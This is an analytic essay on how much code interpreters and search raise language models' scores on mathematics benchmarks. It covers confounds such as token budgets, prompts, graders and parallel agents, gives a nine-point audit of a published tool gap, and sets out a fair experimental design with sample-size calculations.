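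The length limit weakens this defence, because a model can learn in training to finish within 16,384 tokens. *AgentMath* lists what appears to be the same untrained model at 76.0% on AIME 2024 and 67.3% on AIME 2025 without tools. Those scores are 13 to 16 points above Lin and Xu's text scores and close to their trained model's scores with Python. The most likely reason is a higher token limit. If so, much of the gap in the table comes from running out of tokens.

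The benefit of a tool also depends on the kind of computation a problem requires. *BeyondBench* (2025) gave nine models a calculator, a code interpreter or web search on puzzles and algorithmic tasks. Code helped most on every NP-complete task, a class of search problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. A calculator alone raised scores by 12.6% on cryptarithms, where letters stand for digits, and by 7.3% on systems of equations in modular arithmetic. Defining "computational" as "involves arithmetic" would therefore miss the larger effect, which comes from searching through possible solutions.

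*SymCode* (2025) states explicitly that tools help more as mathematics gets harder. It tests a method in which models write their reasoning as algebra code. With this method, GPT-5-nano did slightly worse than with ordinary prose on MATH-500, a set of 500 school competition problems, but gained 13.3 points on AIME. The paper attributes the difference to arithmetic errors that accumulate over long solutions. That may be right, but the model probably had little left to gain on MATH-500, and the AIME gain amounts to four questions on a 30-question exam.

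The MathConstraint results support the narrower claim that solvers help more as a search grows. There is no comparable evidence that code helps more when a problem is hard because it needs an unusual idea. Lin and Xu's ratings, though flawed, suggest that code helps less on such problems.

### Having Python and learning to use it

*Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (Hwang, Lee and Kang, 2026) tested two small Qwen models without Python, with Python but before training to use it, and after that training. The scores are averages over AIME 2024–2026, HMMT February 2025, and BeyondAIME, a harder set from ByteDance. Each model made 16 attempts per problem with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

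| Starting model | Without Python | Python, no further training | Python, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.2% | 29.8% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 65.0% | 62.6% | 78.1% |

Access to Python alone lowered both averages by 2.4 points for these models, which hadn't learned to use it. Either drop could be chance, since the 95% intervals are about ±5 to 6 points, but scores fell in eight of the ten comparisons on individual benchmarks.

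In training, the models first imitated 12,200 solutions in which a larger model wrote a short plan and then worked only in code. This stage cut the 4B model's average to 48.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it by 29.9 points. When its first block of code failed, the trained model still reached the right answer about two-thirds of the time. ASTER-4B, which other researchers had trained from the same starting model to alternate between prose and code, did so 52% of the time.

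After training, the 4B model gained 23.8 points on HMMT and 10.3 on BeyondAIME, the two hardest benchmarks, although it started from similar scores of 50.2% and 45.8%. HMMT has only 30 problems in this test, so the difference could be noise, but it is another reason to doubt that difficulty alone determines the size of a gain.

Hwang and colleagues did not give a text-only model the same reinforcement learning, so their results can't show how much of the rise from 65.0% to 78.1% depends on Python. *AgentMath* includes that control. It trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 20,000 problems, one with solutions in text and one with the heavier calculations rewritten as code. Both then went through reinforcement learning, and each score is an average of 32 runs.

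| Stage | AIME 2024, text → code | AIME 2025, text → code |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 57.1% → 60.5% (3.4) | 49.2% → 53.3% (4.1) |
| After reinforcement learning | 68.7% → 76.2% (7.5) | 57.5% → 67.5% (10.0) |

Comparing the finished code model with the text model before reinforcement learning would give gaps of 19.1 and 18.3 points. Reinforcement learning in text accounts for 11.6 and 8.3 of those points, so roughly half of such a gap would come from training rather than from Python. The advantage of code still grew during training, and the code model needed about 400 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with about 1,600 for the text model.

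The 7.5- and 10.0-point differences compare two models, one trained to use Python and one trained only on text, so they are not quite tool gaps. Developers usually test a single model with and without its tools. If that model learned in training to leave calculations to Python, it may do worse without it than a model trained only on text, which would make the tool gap larger than the differences here. Testing the trained code model without its interpreter would show how much larger, but the paper doesn't report that score.

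The gap can depend on what the model does in the no-tools condition. In *Chain of Methodologies*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a prompting scheme in which the model picks a method, such as analysis or coding, before each step. In an ablation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 25.4% on 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 with a Python interpreter and 14.1% without it, a gap of 11.3 points. Without the interpreter, the model still wrote programs and had to guess their output.

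Two other scores from the same paper are fairer baselines. With ordinary step-by-step prompting and no code, the model scored 20.2%, which reduces the gap to about 5 points. When Liu and colleagues removed only the coding method from their scheme, so the model no longer wrote programs, it scored 23.3%. That reduces the gap to 2.1 points, about one standard error, so most of the original 11.3 points came from making the model rely on a tool it didn't have.

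Using a tool more doesn't necessarily help more. When Lin and Xu rewarded their model for writing code early, it wrote its first program after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and ran code 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed about the same.

### Solutions too long to write in text

Lin and Xu also offer a formal argument that tools expand what a model can do. The first part uses a random oracle, an imaginary box that assigns a random string of m bits to each input and always returns the same string for the same input. Suppose that a solution has to include the box's output. A model that can query the box simply copies the string, while a model without access has to guess it, so

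chance of the solution in text = 2⁻ᵐ × chance of the solution with the tool

For 256 bits, the factor is about 10⁻⁷⁷. Whatever threshold we set for a negligible probability, a long enough string pushes the probability of the solution below it in text, while the probability with the tool stays above it. According to the theory that Lin and Xu build on, reinforcement learning in text can't fix this, because it only changes the probabilities of solutions the model could already produce.

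This part assumes that the model can't work out the string for itself. In ordinary mathematics, a model could in principle carry out any program by hand, one step at a time, so the second part of the argument concerns length. A program that loops over n cases takes a few dozen tokens, whatever n is, but a written account of every case grows with n and eventually exceeds any fixed token budget.

The faster program for Problem 15 checks 531,441 pairs. At ten tokens per pair, writing out the checks would take 5.3 million tokens, more than five times Epoch AI's FrontierMath budget. But the problem can be solved by hand with three cases. The theorem is about whether a model can carry out a particular algorithm within its budget, and a shorter solution counts as a different algorithm. It therefore doesn't imply that a model without tools will fail. That would follow only if the problem had no short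 solution, and the theorem can't be used to work out how many benchmark questions are like that. On AIME 2024, plain Qwen3-8B solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once within 16,384 tokens.

Lin and Xu also count tokens but not running time. A program that tries 2¹⁰⁰ cases can be a few lines long, but it will never finish. Finally, they assume that having a tool can't hurt a model, because the model can always ignore the tool. Their proof shows only that the probability of the text solution stays above zero. That probability can still fall a long way if the model uses code when it shouldn't, which is one possible explanation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 10.9-point loss.

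The theorem explains why the gap should grow with the size of a search that has no shortcut, as it did on MathConstraint, and why a larger token budget for the no-tools run should narrow it. It does not predict how large the gap will be for a frontier model, or whether tools will raise or lower its score.

### From small models to frontier models

The drop that Hwang and colleagues found in models not trained to use tools is weak evidence about o3, GPT-5 or their successors, because developers now give such models that training. All six OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models in MathConstraint scored higher with Python on both sets. But a large model can still score lower with tools, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did.

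The size of the gains carries over less well. On AIME 2025, the AgentMath model with 8 billion parameters scored 17.4 points more with Python than Alibaba's own reasoning model of that size did using text alone. At 30 billion parameters the lead was 1.4 points, and at 235 billion the text-only model led by 1.5 points. The models differed in more than size, since the two larger text-only models were newer releases and the largest AgentMath model was trained without reinforcement learning. In any case, strong models have less room to improve on AIME because scores are capped at 100%.

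Hwang and colleagues tested no model larger than 4 billion parameters and leave open whether their method works for bigger ones. Their result is best treated as a warning, for models of any size, about comparisons that change the training and the tool together. MathConstraint is a better guide to the gap in frontier models because it tested them directly. Of the twelve models, GPT-5.5 had the highest score without tools on the harder set, and it still gained 14.0 points with them. Because the problems come from a generator, an evaluator can enlarge them until a stronger model's score without tools is back near 50%, where differences in how much tools help are easiest to see.

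## Auditing a published comparison and running a fair one

The difference between two scores measures the effect of tools only if nothing else changed between the runs. Developers rarely publish enough detail to confirm this. A reader therefore has to consider each of the other possible differences, work out whether it would widen or narrow the gap, and look for evidence of whether it was present.

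### Nine differences to check

An audit starts by checking that both scores come from the same model, because a mismatch there makes the other checks pointless. The HLE scores that circulated for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 were 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, a gap of 5.5 points. Anthropic's September system card gives 57.8% and 63.8%, a gap of 6.0 points, in a column that covers both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version with safeguards. Taking one score from each source would give a gap of 4.8 or 6.7 points.

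Two runs listed under the same model name may not have used the same model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on nine benchmarks for AI agents, reports that some providers replace a model's weights behind the same API name without notice, and that resellers may serve compressed copies. Safeguards can also bring in a second model. When Anthropic had Fable 5.1 rebuild computer programs, Claude Opus 5 took over at least one turn in 72% of the attempts, though under 1% of all turns. The difference between scores with and without tools grows if the run with tools used a stronger model and shrinks if it used a weaker one. To show that the model was the same, a developer would have to give the exact version, provider and dates of both runs, and the share of turns that another model wrote.

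Higher reasoning effort in the run with tools would normally widen the gap, but the effect is unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues compared two effort levels in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of them. Their abstract says higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which is too strong, because chance would produce a fall in about half the comparisons even if effort made no difference. However, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* notes that Opus 5 sometimes scores worse at its maximum setting, and All Things How reports the same of Opus 4.7 on HLE. The effort labels are also vague. In Kapoor and colleagues' software, "high" meant 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI doesn't disclose what it means for theirs. A useful disclosure would include both the setting and the average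 number of reasoning tokens in each run.

A larger token budget for the run with tools widens the gap if the model would otherwise run out of tokens. On BrowseComp, Claude Mythos Preview's accuracy rose as Anthropic allowed it more tokens. Time limits can matter too. Mythos Preview's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, rose from 82% to 92.1% when Anthropic corrected the tasks and extended the time limits to four hours. A tight time limit puts the run with tools at a disadvantage, because programs and searches take time. The developer should state both limits, how it counts tokens, and how many answers the limits cut off in each run. Stated limits can be wrong. Six days after the date of its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected "a 1M token limit" in one section to "an unlimited token budget".

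Compaction shortens a long transcript so that a model can continue past the size of its context window. It can remove a detail the model needs later, but on balance it probably favours whichever run has it. Compaction doesn't require tools, so an evaluator can offer it in both runs. A reader auditing a comparison can check when compaction starts, what the total limit is, and whether the no-tools run had it.

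Parallel attempts usually raise a score, so they widen the gap between runs with and without tools if only the run with tools has them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 86.6% in a multi-agent set-up, according to Anthropic. A reader needs to know how many agents or attempts each run had and how the system chose its final answer.

The prompt must describe the available tools, so it has to change when they do. Any added advice, such as an instruction to check the answer, can widen the gap between scores with and without tools. Wording alone can make a large difference. Epoch AI reports that when MathArena tested Grok 4 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which requires full proofs, the model scored 12% with the original prompt and 21% with a short one that xAI had used in training. Instructions can also conflict. In one benchmark in Kapoor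 and colleagues' study, agents were instructed to return nothing if they couldn't find the information, but the harness instructions called for an answer with a marker for failure. Some models then submitted their explanation as the answer and lost points. Publishing the full prompts used with and without tools would expose such problems.

Two runs on the same exam can be scored on different sets of questions. Suppose a run with tools crashes on 100 of 2,500 questions and gets 1,500 of the rest right. Its score is 60.0% if the crashes count as wrong and 62.5% if the developer drops them. Kapoor and colleagues found at least one technical obstacle, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of the failed tasks on three benchmarks. The developer should list the questions scored in each run and say how it scored crashes.

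A grader's score may depend on the form of an answer as well as its content. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4, its earlier grader for two tests of scientific figures, sometimes failed to produce a valid grade after a long record of tool use. These failures artificially lowered scores, so they would have made the tool gap look too small. Anthropic switched to a newer grader and re-tested its older models. It also cites evidence that the choice of grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points on DRACO, a benchmark for research reports, without changing the order of the systems. Short mathematical answers leave a grader less discretion, but even there an unchanged ranking would not show that the tool gap is accurate, because the gap depends on how far apart the scores are. The developer should name the grader, publish its instructions, and have people check a sample from each run.

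The number of runs doesn't bias an average, but it matters if a developer reports the best run, because more runs tend to produce a higher best score. Mythos Preview's five runs on a set of software problems with images ranged from 56.4% to 61.4% and averaged 59.0%. Comparing the best run in one condition with the average in the other could therefore produce a 2.4-point gap from noise alone. A list of every run's score would rule this out.

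### Two problems that disclosure does not fix

A model trained to use Python may come to depend on it, so part of the gap between its scores with and without Python can come from that dependence. Full details of both runs wouldn't show how large that part is. Measuring it would take a third run, by a model with the same training minus the tools, and developers are unlikely to train a frontier model just for this comparison.

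The gap is still useful in practice because it measures how much worse this model does when its tools are switched off. It is a poorer guide to how much tools have added to what AI can do in mathematics. One partial remedy is to try several no-tools prompts on separate practice questions and use the best one in the test. In the ablation by Liu and colleagues, a better no-tools prompt removed most of the gap.

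Developers also choose which pairs of scores to publish. If tools add 2 points on each of ten benchmarks, each measured gap has a standard error of 3 points, and a developer publishes only the three largest gaps, those gaps will average about 5.2 points, even though each comes from an honest run. Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 includes an unflattering pair. On GDP.pdf, a test with long professional documents, the model scored 85.4% without tools and 85.1% with them. But for the physics test CritPt, Anthropic published only scores with tools. For proofs that companies grade themselves, Epoch AI suggests announcing the grading guide in advance and publishing the solutions afterwards. Announcing a list of benchmarks and conditions before any run would provide a similar check on tool gaps.

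### The audit of Claude Mythos Preview

The table applies the nine checks to Mythos Preview's 7.9-point gap on HLE, using the HLE section of the April 2026 system card and the general settings given with the card's summary table.

| Check | Without tools | With tools | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model variant | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | None apparent |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum | Maximum | None apparent |
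| Token budget | No total stated; context window of at most 1 million | Up to 3 million in total | Widens it |
| Context management | None listed | Compaction every 50,000 tokens | Probably widens it |
| Parallel attempts | None mentioned | None mentioned | None apparent |
| Prompt | Not given | Not given | Unknown |
| Question subset | No subset mentioned | No subset mentioned | None apparent |
| Grader | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6, plus a review for copied answers | Narrows it slightly |
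| Number of runs | Average of five | Average of five | None |

Anthropic describes the no-tools run only as reasoning without tools, so its token limit has to be inferred. Under the general settings, context windows vary between tests and never exceed 1 million tokens. Without compaction, a model can't continue past its window, so the no-tools run had at most a third of the budget of the run with tools. It may have had much less, because a developer can also limit the length of a single response. In its September card, Anthropic mentions a limit of 128,000 output tokens in the public version of Fable 5.1. A similar limit would have given the no-tools run less than a twentieth of the budget of the run with tools.

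A higher limit helps only on questions where the model would have reached the lower one. The budget above 1 million tokens could explain the whole 7.9-point gap only if it turned about 200 wrong answers into correct ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens the model used on HLE. On BrowseComp, also with a limit of 3 million, it used an average of 226,000 tokens per task. At most 22.6% of those tasks can have passed 1 million, since a larger share would have made the average higher. This doesn't rule out the larger budget as the explanation, but with so low an average, very long attempts were probably rare.

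Results for two later models are more informative, because Anthropic tested both without compaction.

| Model, HLE | Without tools | With tools | Tool gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

Opus 5 started from almost the same score as Mythos Preview and gained nearly as much. The 0.9-point difference between their gains is well within the noise, so it isn't evidence that compaction and the larger budget helped Mythos Preview much. Fable 5.1 had a cap of 1 million total tokens in both runs, which removes the known imbalance. Its gain was 3.8 points smaller than Mythos Preview's, or about two standard errors. However, Fable 5.1 also scored higher without tools, and by then Anthropic had restricted page retrieval and extended its blocklist.

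Most of the 7.9 points therefore probably come from the tools, although evidence from other models can't prove it. Anthropic could largely settle the question from its existing logs by counting the questions on which the run with tools passed 1 million tokens, and the no-tools answers that were cut off by a limit. It has published similar information for OfficeQA, a test that uses old US Treasury documents, where it reported that the 128,000-token limit cut off none of Fable 5.1's attempts.

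### Products that run several agents

xAI describes Grok 4 Heavy as several agents that work on a task in parallel and then evaluate one another's outputs. OpenAI describes GPT-5 Pro as a version of GPT-5 that thinks for longer and uses parallel computation. Leaderboards often list such products in the same column as models that answer once.

On FrontierMath in 2025, GPT-5 Pro with Python scored 18.6 points higher than GPT-5 without tools. That gap overstates the effect of Python, because 5.8 of the points come from the switch to GPT-5 Pro. With GPT-5 in both runs, Python added 12.8 points.

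The gain from parallel attempts depends on how the system picks its answer. Suppose that five agents each independently have a 60% chance of solving a problem, and that all wrong attempts give the same wrong answer. A majority vote is then right 68% of the time. If each agent has a 40% chance, the vote is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single agent. A system that could always recognise a correct answer would succeed 99% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second. A code interpreter can bring a system closer to those rates by letting the agents test each candidate answer. Tools may therefore help a parallel system more than a single model, and measuring this requires running the parallel system itself without tools.

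Outside evaluators couldn't run that test on Grok 4 Heavy in 2025. It had no API, and on xAI's website it searched so readily that it often found write-ups of problems Epoch AI wanted it to solve unaided. xAI suggested sampling the ordinary Grok 4 several times instead and choosing the best solution. This overestimates Grok 4 Heavy if the person choosing knows the answer, because Grok 4 Heavy has to choose without it.

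In MathArena's IMO evaluation, Grok 4 wrote 32 solutions to each problem and then judged them in pairs in a knockout tournament. A full bracket of 32 takes 31 comparisons, so each submitted solution requires about 63 model calls instead of one. MathArena had earlier found that this method almost doubled models' performance on proofs. If only the run with tools used such a procedure, a reader could easily attribute the improvement to the tools.

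A fair token count includes every agent. In Anthropic's multi-agent tests of Fable 5.1, each agent could use 1 million tokens, so a team of five could use five times as many as a single agent. Anthropic therefore plotted scores against the total tokens used by all agents. On the program-rebuilding test, the team reached a score of 0.6 in half the time a single agent needed, but at a higher cost.

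### How rarely models share a harness

Comparing models is also difficult because each developer usually tests its own model in its own harness. Kapoor and colleagues checked how often earlier work had tested different models with the same scaffold, the part of the harness that contains the prompts, tools and control logic. Their nine benchmarks cover coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Only two had earlier results for four or more of the listed models with the same scaffold. Some models had only been tested without tools on a given benchmark. The survey doesn't include a mathematics benchmark, so it is indirect evidence about AIME or HLE.

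A shared scaffold can still favour one model. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's models with SeeAct. Specialised scaffolds beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software problems.

An evaluator can measure one model's tool gap by using the same harness for all its runs, but should use at least two harnesses to rank several models by their gaps and check whether the ranking holds across them. An evaluator can also check a new harness by running it on a model with a published score. Anthropic did this for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and measured 42.3% for Opus 4.6, compared with MathArena's 47.0%. The olympiad has only six problems, so part of that difference may be chance.

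### A fair experiment

The experiment uses one model in the four conditions of the two-by-two design.

1. Choose the model version, effort setting, questions, grader and main comparison in advance. Label each question by type, such as exhaustive search, symbolic calculation, specialised knowledge or conceptual argument, before anyone sees a result.
2. Give all four conditions the same total token limit, the same compaction and the same number of attempts per answer.
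3. Write one prompt and change only the lines that describe the tools.
4. Run the four conditions over the same days, in mixed order, and repeat each several times.
5. Grade only the final answers, without telling the grader which condition they came from.
6. Publish every transcript, with the result and token count for each question.

Running the tests with and without tools over the same days protects the comparison if the provider changes the model partway through. If all the no-tools runs took place in one week and the runs with tools in the next, such a change would look like an effect of tools.

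Evaluators should run a short pilot before the full experiment to check that the tools work. On two of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, agents had at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they solved the task. Some of these failures are the model's own mistakes and should count in the result. But if the sandbox lacks a library listed as available in the prompt, the evaluator should fix this and start again.

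Published logs let other people find mistakes that the evaluator missed. Kapoor and colleagues discarded a set of customer-service benchmark runs they had already paid for after their log analysis showed that one scaffold's prompt contained examples from the test. Any run with search also needs contamination checks, which require logs. For a private benchmark, an evaluator can withhold the text and still publish the outcome, token count and number of tool calls for each question.

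### Whether tool output should count toward the budget

An equal token limit means little until the evaluator decides whether it covers the text that tools return. There is a good case for counting that text, because the model has to process it and someone has to pay for the processing. If it didn't count, a model with search could read an entire textbook while the no-tools run stayed within a strict limit.

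The argument against counting tool output toward the token budget is that it leaves the model fewer tokens for reasoning. A 30,000-token paper uses almost a third of a 100,000-token budget, and only one lemma in it may be relevant. Without tools, the model can use the whole budget for reasoning. Under a tight limit, counting tool output can therefore shrink the measured gain from tools or even make it negative.

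How tokens are counted can matter more than either argument. Suppose a model makes 20 tool calls and each adds 5,000 tokens to the transcript, including the text of the call itself. The final transcript has 100,000 tokens. After every call, the harness sends the whole transcript back to the model, so the 20 requests total 1,050,000 input tokens. Depending on the counting method, the same work could use a tenth of a 1-million-token budget or exceed it. Kapoor and colleagues also found that providers count tokens in different ways.

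A sensible rule is to count each token once, whether the model wrote it or read it, and to set the token limit high enough that few runs reach it. The evaluator should record written and read tokens separately so that readers can check whether the result changes when only written tokens count. Sandbox computation should be limited by time rather than counted as tokens, because replacing written steps with computation is part of the benefit being tested.

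A model may also use more tokens with tools than without them, even when the limits are equal. If it averages 200,000 tokens per question with tools and 50,000 without, the evaluator can also run four no-tools attempts per question and take the most common answer. This would use about as many tokens as one attempt with tools. If it scored as high, the tools would have no advantage over repeated attempts using the same number of tokens.

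### How many questions the experiment needs

The number of questions needed depends on the true gap, g, and on the share of questions, d, whose result changes in either direction when the model gets tools. With one run in each condition on n questions, the paired formula gives a standard error of √((d − g²) / n).

A gap counts as significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Because of noise, the measured gap will fall more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one in 20% of experiments. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, known as 80% power, the true gap therefore has to equal 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, standard errors. Solving for n gives

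n = 2.8² × (d − g²) / g²

Suppose the true gap is 5 points and results change on 15% of questions: tools correct 10% that were wrong and make 5% wrong that were right. Then n is 7.84 × 0.1475 / 0.0025, or about 460 questions. The 15% is an assumption that a pilot should replace. If results changed on 10% of questions, n would be about 310, and if they changed on 30%, it would be about 930.

The same formula gives the smallest gap that a single pair of runs can detect on an existing benchmark, again assuming 15% of questions change.

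| Benchmark | Questions | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, both exams of one year | 30 | None |
| ArXivMath, June 2026 | 49 | 14.4 points |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1-3, private set | 285 | 6.3 points |
| HLE, mathematics | 1,025 | 3.4 points |
| HLE, full exam | 2,500 | 2.2 points |

On AIME, a gap of 15 points would be only 2.3 standard errors from zero, even if the tools never turned a right answer wrong. Reaching 80% power requires 2.8 standard errors.

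Repeated runs help if many of the changes are random. The variance of the change per question is d − g². Suppose that 0.10 of the 0.1475 comes from randomness between attempts and the rest from real differences in how much tools help. Four runs per question in each condition would cut the random part to 0.025 and the number of questions needed to about 230. But that would take about 910 attempts in each condition, while single runs on more questions would take only 460. It is therefore better to spend money on new questions when they are available, and extra runs make sense when the benchmark is fixed. Extra runs also help less when most questions are either reliably solved or reliably failed. On a science benchmark in Anthropic's September card, two-thirds of the tasks were of this kind, and most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks.

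Finer comparisons need more questions. With 460 questions split equally among three problem types, the smallest detectable gap within one type is about 8.6 points. Detecting a 5-point interaction, where the effect of code differs by 5 points with and without search, would take roughly 900 questions if the two effects vary independently.

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, or $1.84 each. At that rate, testing 460 questions in four conditions would cost about $3,400 with one run per question in each condition, and $13,500 with four. Those prices are from 2025 and other kinds of tasks, so a frontier model that regularly used several hundred thousand tokens per question could cost many times more.
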